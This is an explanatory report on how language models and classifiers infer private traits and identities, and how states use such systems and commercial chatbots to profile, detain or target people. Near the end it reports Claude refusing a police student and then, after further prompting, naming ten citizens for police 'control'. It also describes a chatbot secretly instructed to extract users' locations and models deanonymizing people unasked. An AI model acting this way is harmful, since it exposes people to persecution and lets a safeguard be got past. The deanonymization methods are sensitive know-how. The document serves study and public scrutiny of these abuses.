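In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to predict personal traits from the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who had shared their profiles and had about 170 Likes each on average. They reduced the Likes to at most 100 numbers per person and trained simple linear models on them. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly told which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 95% for Black and white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, 82% for Christians and Muslims, and 75% for lesbian and straight women. The lowest figure was 60%, for whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

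Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied mostly on likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, each of which was only weak evidence. Some connections would have been hard to guess. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score.

These percentages come from comparing pairs of people, one from each group, so they don't show how precise a classifier would be if an official used it to search a whole population. Some traits are also much harder to predict than others. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between actual incomes and incomes predicted from Likes and status updates, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

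Both studies had to train a model on people whose traits were known. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, skipped that step and asked language models to guess. They took 520 Reddit profiles from forums where people tend to reveal personal facts, and labelled up to eight traits per profile by hand, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 98% for sex. In one of their examples, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

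The researchers inferred the labels themselves, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers, who could also be wrong. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. The simulated users were told not to reveal this information, but the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time.

### From a trait to a name

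Before police can arrest an anonymous critic over a post, they have to connect the account to a person. In 2026, several teams measured how often language models can do that from text alone.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. For larger tests, they used language models to summarise profiles, shortlist similar ones and choose the best match, keeping only matches with high confidence scores.

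| Task | Candidates | Found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 338 Hacker News users | Anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Match the older and newer posts of 5,000 Reddit users | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Match 9,781 Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method, developed to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1% of the LinkedIn users' accounts at the same precision.

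Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how many careful users the method would find, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. They are more confident about precision. By their estimate, the method would still find 9% of the people who have a match among the candidates, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. That estimate is shaky because it requires no more than about one false match per million people without a true match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. A single false match among them would have cut the precision to about 4%.

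Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that a model may identify someone without being asked to. They gave agents anonymized records and an overlapping second source, and asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases. They also repeated the Netflix attack with 1,000 customers. When the agent knew only two of a customer's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly wrong, GPT-5 picked the right customer 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the purpose-built method. In a third test, an agent with web access read 40 search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006. For ten of them, it produced names that the researchers could confirm.

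In the newest study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and removed the names. The best five of their 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, whose use no supplier can monitor. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision to between 89% and 97%. With web search turned off, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. All 822 people had a public presence online, so the figures would be lower for people with little about them on the web.

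### The dispute over faces

It is much harder to tell what a classifier has found in a face than in a text, where a reader can usually see which words gave the writer away. The best-known dispute is over a 2018 study of sexual orientation, which Kosinski and Wang summarise and defend in *Author Note*. They took more than 35,000 photographs from a dating site, used existing face-recognition software to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. Given one gay and one straight man, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time from one photograph of each and 91% from five. For women the figures were 71% and 83%. Everyone in the sample was white and American, and the study left out bisexual people. Kosinski and Wang say the results disturbed them and that they published them as a warning.

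In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the classifier had mostly picked up grooming and photographic style. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow, and young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have beards. Eyeshadow alone distinguished a lesbian from a straight woman in 63% of pairs. Answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things such as makeup, hair length and outdoor work did so in 70% of pairs, almost as good as the classifier with one photograph.

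They also suspected the camera angle. A selfie taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they think straight men take more of their selfies that way. Face-recognition software is meant to ignore such differences, but another researcher used the same software's output to pick out faces turned to the right, and classified all 576 test images correctly.

Kosinski and Wang agree that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but they think face shape matters too. The outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. The classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures as on the dating site's, and two other teams replicated the study with their own data. They add that the danger would remain even if grooming explained all the results, because people make many of these choices unconsciously and might have to change how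 they live to remove the clues.

The Facebook test is weak evidence against the critics, since people choose those pictures themselves too. The outline test is better evidence, although the camera angle also changes an outline. Photographs taken under standard conditions would be a fairer test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges did no better than chance on such photographs. If the critics are right, a classifier like this would threaten people with profile pictures online but would probably do much worse on identity-card photographs.

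### What if the label is wrong?

A high score also means little unless the labels measure what they are meant to. Kosinski and colleagues assigned ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures, so their 95% score measures how well Likes predict how a person looks to a labeller. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* points out that perceived ethnicity can differ from how people see themselves and from the box they tick on a form. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that a face image can be enough to determine a person's sexuality.

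Other categories are even less closely tied to a trait of the person. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a paper that claimed to recognise "criminals" from identity photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. A conviction depends on police and courts as well as on the person convicted, and the classifier could have learned any difference between the two sets of photographs. Similarly, if hotel staff marked guests as "difficult" on a hunch, a classifier trained on those marks might match the staff's judgment for 90% of new guests. It would give every guest a score to two decimal places, but it would have learned only whom the staff dislike.

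People can suffer for a label whether or not it is true. Kosinski and colleagues describe a shop that sends vouchers for maternity clothes to an unmarried woman whose family would punish her for being pregnant. The vouchers endanger her even if she is not pregnant. Kosinski and Wang consider a classifier as accurate as theirs that scores 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, police who worked from that list would pursue all 100. The straight men would find it hard to clear themselves, because no document proves that someone is not gay.

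### Can people remove the clues?

The usual way to anonymize a text is to delete names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that does this, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where a user had stated the fact outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the traits human readers had found easiest to spot, and by 8 points for the hardest.

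Wen and Li compared several ways of altering a text. They used 143 of their interviews, each previously solved by at least one model, and tested them against 12 model set-ups.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average success | Best model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 97% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.4% | 62% | 85% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.5% | 46% | 66% |
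| Paraphrase only the risky passages | 0.9% | 48% | 73% |
| Redact the risky passages | 2.6% | 35% | 56% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% | 57% |

Masking helps little because an ordinary description of a job, a project and a span of years can fit just one person. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps most of that description. Redaction works better if it removes the right passages. Wen and Li found those passages with a small open-weight language model they trained on records of earlier attacks, so this protection need not be expensive. But the distinctive passages it removes may be the writer's reason for posting.

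Rewriting a post also has to protect its author from models released after it was published. On the masked and paraphrased interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 19% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 65% at its highest reasoning setting. The two models differ in more than age, so the gap doesn't measure progress alone. But anyone who has saved the text can try again with each new model, and the author can't change the saved copy.

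### False clues, altered photographs and silence

False details gave the lowest average in the table, and none of the 12 set-ups could identify the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews. But several models detected the contradictions, classified them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the text untrue, so a witness or a journalist cannot use this method. The method may put somebody else at risk too. In the main experiment, when the right person was in a model's search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

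Planting false clues works better against a retrained classifier when many people do it. If lots of customers who have never gardened began to write about frost, the likelihood ratio of that clue would fall towards 1, and a retrained classifier would give it less weight. Real gardeners would then be harder to find. One person who plants false clues doesn't change the statistics, because the classifier still learns from everybody else, and it may have other clues about that person.

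Photographs are harder to disguise. Someone can take off their glasses or hold the camera differently, but the outline test suggests that a fair amount of information may survive even a drastic change. Altering one picture also helps little if others are available, since the classifier did much better with five photographs than with one. Software can make small changes to an image that people barely notice but that alter the numbers a face-recognition program produces. These changes work against the programs they were designed for, but whoever runs the classifier can put other photographs through the same software and train on the results, or wait for a better program, while the pictures already online stay as they are. The person also cannot alter the photograph in a police or passport file.

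Saying less works better against attempts to link accounts than against attribute inference. In the film forums, at 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. For attribute inference, Kosinski and colleagues could guess better than chance from a single Like, and each further Like added less than the one before, so somebody with 300 Likes would gain little by deleting half of them. Deleting only the revealing ones would not help much either, since the model hardly depended on them.

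Silence is the only one of these defences that retraining cannot simply undo, because a classifier cannot learn from posts that were never written. But a better method can extract more from the posts that exist. When Lermen and colleagues searched for the LinkedIn users' accounts with embeddings alone, they found 4.4% at 99% precision. When they added a language model to reason about the most likely candidates, they found 45% from the same posts. Silence also requires the greatest sacrifice, since a critic who stops posting has given up the criticism that the police wanted to stop.

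### Why one person's silence is not enough

A classifier can learn what a trait looks like from people who disclose it, then infer the trait in people who don't. Partnership on AI uses the term "privacy dependencies", from the researchers Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, to describe how each person's privacy depends on that of similar people. Most privacy law, by contrast, gives people rights over their own data.

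Friends reveal even more. Suppose that a gardener's friends each have a 30% chance of gardening too, and that the figure is 10% for the friends of everyone else. A customer of the online shop has never mentioned frost, bought twine or followed a page about birds, but four of her ten friends belong to gardening clubs. If the friends count as independent clues, the likelihood ratio is

(0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9⁶) ≈ 18

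That is the same ratio as for the four clues together, so the shop again calculates a probability of 67%, but this time the only information it uses about her is who her friends are. Real friends share habits and know one another, which would weaken the result. But the method also works on serious traits. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier research that predicted sexual orientation from a user's place in the Facebook friendship network.

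Members of small minorities are also easier to single out, even in a dataset without names, because few other people in it share their combination of traits. To hide, a member would need friends, relatives and other members to keep quiet too, including those who live abroad or see no danger in speaking openly.

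## How have purpose-built state systems turned scores into detention, denial and attack?

Governments have already built systems that help them choose people to detain, deport or bomb. Most of these systems rely on cruder clues than the Likes, film reviews and friendships that researchers have tested. A system may flag someone because a phone has dropped off the network, or because somebody other than a car's owner is filling it with petrol.

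### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Since late 2016, China has interned Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in its north-western region of Xinjiang, in what it calls vocational training centres. By 2019, estimates of the number held ran to a million. The government says it is fighting terrorism, and some Uyghurs had carried out deadly attacks on civilians in the years before the internments began. One of the main systems the police use to pick people out is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor.

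Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that officials use to send it data and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers could read the app's source code and recreate many of its forms and menus, but they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not see how the central system worked.

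The platform collects data on everybody in the region. It draws on cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, and records of parcels, electricity and petrol. Since July 2016, drivers have had to swipe their identity cards before filling up. Officials type in much of the rest during street checks and home visits, including a person's height, blood type, car colour, and religious and political status. The app links all of it to the person's national identity number. Xinjiang has sent out some 200,000 people for these checks and visits since 2014.

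Many of the flags concern small departures from what the authorities consider normal. The platform sends an alert when someone uses a phone registered to another person, leaves their home district without permission, stays abroad "too long" or uses an unusual amount of electricity. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. It also prompts officers to investigate people because of their relatives, for example when a relative got a new phone number.

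An official then looks into the alert and decides whether the police should investigate further. For high electricity use, the official chooses an explanation from a menu: new appliances, building work, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation at all. Some flags take effect at checkpoints, where the app lists three responses to a person the equipment has matched: collect information, hold for questioning or arrest at once. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day, and agreed that he should stay at home.

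Leaked police bulletins give some idea of how often a flag led to detention. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published them in 2019 as part of the China Cables. A specialist in classified Chinese documents judged them authentic, but the Chinese embassy in London called them fabrications. Over about a week in June 2017, the platform named 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* lists what happened to them.

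| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a "training centre" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times concludes that officials thought almost everyone on the list deserved detention or closer surveillance. Their decisions do not show that the flags were accurate, because officials had been told to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, and the record contains no other outcome to check the flags against. Under the same orders, officials might have produced a similar table from a list of names drawn at random.

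An official who helped to operate the system described the effect of such orders to Human Rights Watch. At first, the official said, the police arrested people they accused of spreading terrorist videos or funding a banned group. Then superiors set arrest quotas, and the police began to take people at random, including drunks, people who argued in the neighbourhood and people they considered lazy. Later the officials were worn out and rarely marked anyone as suspicious, although the platform kept sending alerts. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and close the case when he said yes.

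A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed its entries on more than 2,000 detainees, and Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of them as close relatives. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang the number. Other reasons include studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being young. About 10% of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none of these alleges that the detainee had committed or planned violence. About four in five of the detainees in this group were listed because of what a relative had supposedly done. The spreadsheet covers only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others received calls from abroad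 and stayed free.

A second leaked list concerns whether to keep people in the camps or release them. According to *The Karakax List*, an analysis by the researcher Adrian Zenz, it covers 311 people from one county, all related to someone who had gone abroad and not come back. The document repeatedly mentions the platform, but officials wrote the verdicts.

### Is the Xinjiang platform machine learning?

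The cameras and checkpoints use trained face-recognition models. Sania and colleagues also cite several "Uyghur detection" algorithms, which classify people by ethnicity, in cameras that feed the platform.

The way the platform flags people looks much simpler. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appears to use if-then rules, such as one that calls for an investigation if a driver is not the vehicle's registered owner. Sania and colleagues also conclude that rules, not learned predictions, determined who was detained. But James Mulvenon, the specialist who authenticated the bulletins, told ICIJ that the platform uses machine learning to replace human judgment. The app's code supports Human Rights Watch's account of the app's alerts, but the central system might combine or rank them in ways that can't be seen in the app.

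Newer Chinese designs still use rules. In patents that China Media Project (2026) examined, a person counts as high risk after spreading inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month, going more than a year without steady work, or staying indoors for a week. Counting days requires no machine learning, although a police force might well use a language model to decide which comments are inflammatory. It is uncertain whether police will deploy all of these systems.

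The Communist Party, rather than any classifier, decided that ordinary religious practice and foreign contacts were grounds for internment, and it built the camps. Another bulletin concerns 4,341 people from Xinjiang who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. It orders that any who are still abroad be arrested at the border if officials cannot rule out terrorism. An official could list those 4,341 people from the consular records alone.

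### What the procurement records add

Officials have since also used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and in one county to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for a scheme that sends them to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC also built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. It is unclear how officials use the system there.

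The newest evidence on purchases covers a much wider area: Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, traced surveillance supply chains there through government and company records. These included 346,298 procurement records dating from 2013 to January 2026, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Police bureaus were the main buyers, and their purchases included AI-based biometric equipment. They bought largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, remained major suppliers.

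C4ADS found the records by searching for phrases that the security services use. One phrase refers to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons", and another to an alarm that identifies people who are not Han Chinese, the country's majority. Official paperwork therefore uses these categories, some of which are explicitly ethnic. But a tender shows only what an office wanted to buy and who offered to supply it. The equipment may have worked badly or gone unused, and the records do not connect it to particular arrests.

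The supply of surveillance technology is hard to cut off. American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state over 25 years, and brought predictive policing to the country, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). An earlier study by C4ADS (2026) found that 2024 and 2025 plans for Xinjiang data centres still referred to American and Taiwanese technology. However, Kondi finds that China's own industry has grown so large that sanctions on named manufacturers now have less effect, and recommends also targeting distributors and end users.

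### Lavender

In Gaza, a high score could lead to an air strike. The Israeli army's intelligence Unit 8200 developed the Lavender system to identify members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most public details come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report for +972 Magazine, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

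Sania and colleagues classify Lavender as confirmed machine learning because its developers had described the method. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers start with a list of known members of a group and a much larger population about whom they know little. The program learns what distinguishes the known members from the larger population. The online shop could do the same with a list of customers who belong to gardening clubs, without a list of customers known not to garden.

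Without confirmed non-members, the developers cannot count false positives directly, so somebody has to check a sample of the flagged people by hand, using a clear definition of membership. Abraham's sources said that officers checked several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong, after which the army gave general approval to use the lists. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly. But the sources also said that the army's definition of a militant was vague and changed over time, which makes the 10% figure less reliable. Some of the clues were also weak. Sania and colleagues mention frequent changes of phone and address, which are common among civilians in a war.

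The officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. This check catches women whom the program marked by mistake, but not male civilians.

The army disputes this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives. The developers' account of the method makes the first denial hard to accept. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether analysts verify each target, because officers under pressure can ignore a rule that requires it. Sania and colleagues treat the rule as a safeguard that was mostly not followed in practice.

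According to Abraham's sources, commanders decided to accept Lavender's names almost automatically, to strike many of the men at home with their families, and to allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Commanders could have given the same orders about a list compiled by hand, but analysts would have needed far longer to name 37,000 people, and the officers said they were under constant pressure for more targets. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, though nobody has confirmed this.

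### Sfera

Moscow's Sfera system has a much narrower task, which is to compare the faces of metro passengers with stored photographs. Its developers have confirmed that it uses machine learning. Sania and colleagues describe it as a payment system that officials presented as a way to modernise the metro. Passengers choose to pay by face, but police can use station cameras to compare anyone's face with a list of wanted people.

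The system draws on passport, local-government and public-service databases, and its developers trained it partly on data from an app that people used to expose the identities of strangers. By 2022, it had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Sania and colleagues take that number from OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests. The count includes only cases the group learned of, so the true total may be higher.

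Residents who had joined earlier protests said police had arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. Face recognition cannot predict who will protest, so somebody in the police had to put past protesters on the watch list and decide that this was reason enough to stop them. Sfera then let the police find them without waiting outside their homes.

Little is publicly known about how officers check a match before acting on it. A 2022 Russian law limits the handling and transfer of biometric data but exempts the police and the intelligence services.

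### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration officers use records from many owners, including data from Flock Safety's number-plate cameras. Sania and colleagues chose Flock, a private company whose network covers more than 6,000 cities, as their American case. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing with the police has given federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict its use. Officers have to record why they are searching the network, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to learn anything from.

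Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses software from the data company Palantir to combine such records. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to help decide whom to deport first and track people who leave on their own. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide and an ICE officer's sworn testimony. ELITE shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a confidence score for their current address.

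That score rates an address. It does not assess whether someone is dangerous, or even whether the law allows ICE to deport them, which depends on immigration records and the government's priorities. A simple rule that favours recent entries from reliable sources could produce such a score without machine learning. The score mainly helps officers find where a visit is likely to succeed, much as the current addresses on Dutch population cards did.

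Some of ELITE's addresses come from the health department, and people had provided them for other reasons. Several states sued to keep data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, out of immigration enforcement. The government argued that immigration law entitled ICE to the information. In December 2025, a federal judge allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses from those states, but not medical records. Such data-sharing agreements and court orders determine how many people the tool can find, however good its scores are.

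Screening visa holders is closer to classifying opinions. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. In June, the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their accounts public. Officials describe a visa as a privilege the government can withdraw.

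The best evidence on how officials chose people comes from a trial that summer, and it suggests that people did the sorting, first activists and then government analysts. A senior official testified that his office had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or to Jews. His staff wrote reports on between 100 and 200 of them. The government denied having any policy of deporting people for their views, but in September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. This evidence does not rule out a larger role for AI in cancelling other visas, but the cases with the fullest public record can be explained without it.

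### Six systems compared

In their 2026 paper, Sania and colleagues compared Lavender, Sfera, the Xinjiang platform, Flock, British police vans with live face recognition and an Amsterdam programme for checking welfare applications. They followed each system through ten stages: initial idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They chose systems that had credible evidence of AI use and enough public documentation in English, and that came from different kinds of political regime. They did most of the research in July and August 2025. Their sources included court testimony, tenders, audits, leaked screenshots and press investigations.

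The evidence that these systems use machine learning is uneven.

| System | Country | What is known about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Flock number-plate cameras | United States | Model unpublished; reading plates implies computer vision |
| Live face-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Confirmed by the vendor and outside testers |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Confirmed; an "explainable boosting machine" |
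| Lavender | Israel | Confirmed by developers; positive-unlabelled learning |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Confirmed for surveillance; detentions seem to follow rules |
| Sfera | Russia | Confirmed by developers; face recognition |

Sania and colleagues did not find the significant differences they had expected between democracies and autocracies in the features that help authoritarian practices. Pooled administrative data, exemptions for the police and safeguards that users could ignore appeared in both, in different combinations. In Britain, for instance, police officers had wide discretion over when using the vans was proportionate, and procedures differed from one deployment to the next. Centralised systems escaped oversight because few institutions could veto them, while Flock's scattered network did so because no single body was responsible.

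The comparison is better at showing how abuse can happen than at explaining what causes it. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work, so it is not very surprising that they found enabling features in all six systems. The six cases were chosen partly because they were well documented, so they cannot show how common these features are. The features occur under every kind of regime, but their consequences can differ. An unaccountable search for a number plate and an unaccountable internment both count as weak oversight in this scheme. Sania and colleagues warn against comparing the systems by scale or impact.

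### Why Amsterdam stopped

Of the six, only SlimmeCheck has officially come to an end. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to pick out applications that deserved a closer look for mistakes or fraud. Its model learns a separate curve for each characteristic of an applicant and adds up the results:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

This model resembles the linear classifier described earlier but uses curves instead of fixed weights. A caseworker can see how much each characteristic contributed to the score, whereas people in Xinjiang who set off an alarm often never learned why.

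The city tested the model before relying on it and let outsiders examine the results. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship, and people with non-Western nationalities, more often than others. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the developers then reweighted the training data, which reduced the bias in their tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the ones that deserved investigation.

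The officials ended the project, citing evaluation data that showed the model did worse than the existing procedure. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments set clear failure criteria before a pilot starts, because this makes it easier for officials to withdraw a system without embarrassment.

Amsterdam could also check its scores, because an investigation of a welfare application ends in a finding about income or living arrangements. Officials wanted fewer needless investigations, so they counted false positives as failures. By contrast, the Xinjiang bulletin presents the 5,508 people whom the police had not yet managed to detain as unfinished work.

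## How have states used general-purpose language models to sort people?

A subsidiary of a state-owned contractor supplied the Xinjiang platform, and a military intelligence unit developed Lavender. Police officers and small contractors can now do some of the same work by typing instructions to a commercial chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from chatbot companies, which look for abuse among their customers, ban the accounts involved and sometimes publish their findings.

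The fullest account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes surveillance operations that Anthropic stopped between January and July 2026, and it ties nearly all of them to governments or people working for governments. Some users had Claude label posts or people, which is classification in the sense used so far. Others had already chosen their targets and wanted reports on them. A third group had Claude write the software for a surveillance system, which it could do without seeing data about the people under surveillance. Several operations combined these uses.

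### Labelling posts in batches

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform with Claude for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for every answer. The six groups were urban, rural, clerical, military, youth and diaspora. The platform also recorded where people in the diaspora lived and whether they supported or opposed the government.

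Nobody had to train a classifier for this. Processing posts in batches saves money because 25 posts can share one set of instructions. If the instructions take 300 tokens, they add 12 tokens per post instead of 300.

The labels are less precise than they look because the categories overlap. A young conscript in Tehran is urban, military and young, so his label depends on which category the model assigns. The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret, because a rating of "high confidence" is itself text the model generated. Users can find out how often such answers are right only by checking them against people whose home and politics are known, and Anthropic mentions no such check.

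The platform turned its results into briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of a government report. The briefings broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives. The same user had Claude write posts for people who were probably fake, some supporting the Iranian government and some opposing it, and appeared to be building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts.

Anthropic concludes that the user was, or worked for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The platform closely resembles one in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure describes fake accounts that join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, copy the member lists and eventually help break into members' devices. The platform built with Claude was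 still a pilot, and there is no evidence that anyone had used these later stages against real targets. The connection to a state is also indirect, since the customers were probably in the Gulf but have not been identified.

A leak from China shows a similar method applied to news articles. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the data totalled 300 gigabytes and included 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. According to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which analysed a small part of the data, each article came with the same prompt instructing a language model to act as a meticulous annotator and put the article in one of 38 categories.

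Many of the categories were ordinary, such as "culture" and "sports". The three with the highest priority were military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included social problems and emergencies. One article in the dataset advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. When China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot the prompt and an article, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read.

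The stated purpose in the prompt is "public opinion monitoring", which in China means tracking online discussion for government and business clients. China Media Project suspects that Baidu made the dataset but could not confirm it, and nobody has established whether a regulator asked for the dataset. The labels may have been meant for training another model, since a large model's outputs can be used to train a smaller one.

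These labels apply to articles, so finding critics would take another step. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes such a step in a moderation service that Baidu sells. The service uses labels on posts to rate the people who wrote them. Users who repeatedly break the rules accumulate risk scores, and higher scores bring stronger responses.

Chinese companies still employ people to judge the harder cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools do the initial scan and human reviewers make the final decision, especially where users write in slang or coded language. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, ASPI found that reviewers were most commonly offered between $420 and $840 a month. Employers often expected them to report false positives, false negatives and new slang so that engineers could improve the system.

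### Naming people and reporting on them

In another case, Anthropic banned a cluster of accounts that it linked to three users in local Chinese security bodies: one in a municipal cyber police unit, a student at a police academy and one in a state security bureau. They worked on what the party-state calls "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent.

The student asked Claude to process material for a weekly stability report. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". It sorted them by what the police should do to them, such as stop them from delivering petitions, summon them for coercive "talks", or closely monitor their movements and communications.

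It is unclear how much Claude contributed to the choice. The material the student supplied may have included the ten names, in which case Claude sorted people the police already knew about. The guidance may also have been an academic exercise. Anthropic does not report that police summoned, followed or detained any of the ten.

The cyber police unit automated more of its work. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to collect posts through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. The accounts it tracked included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China.

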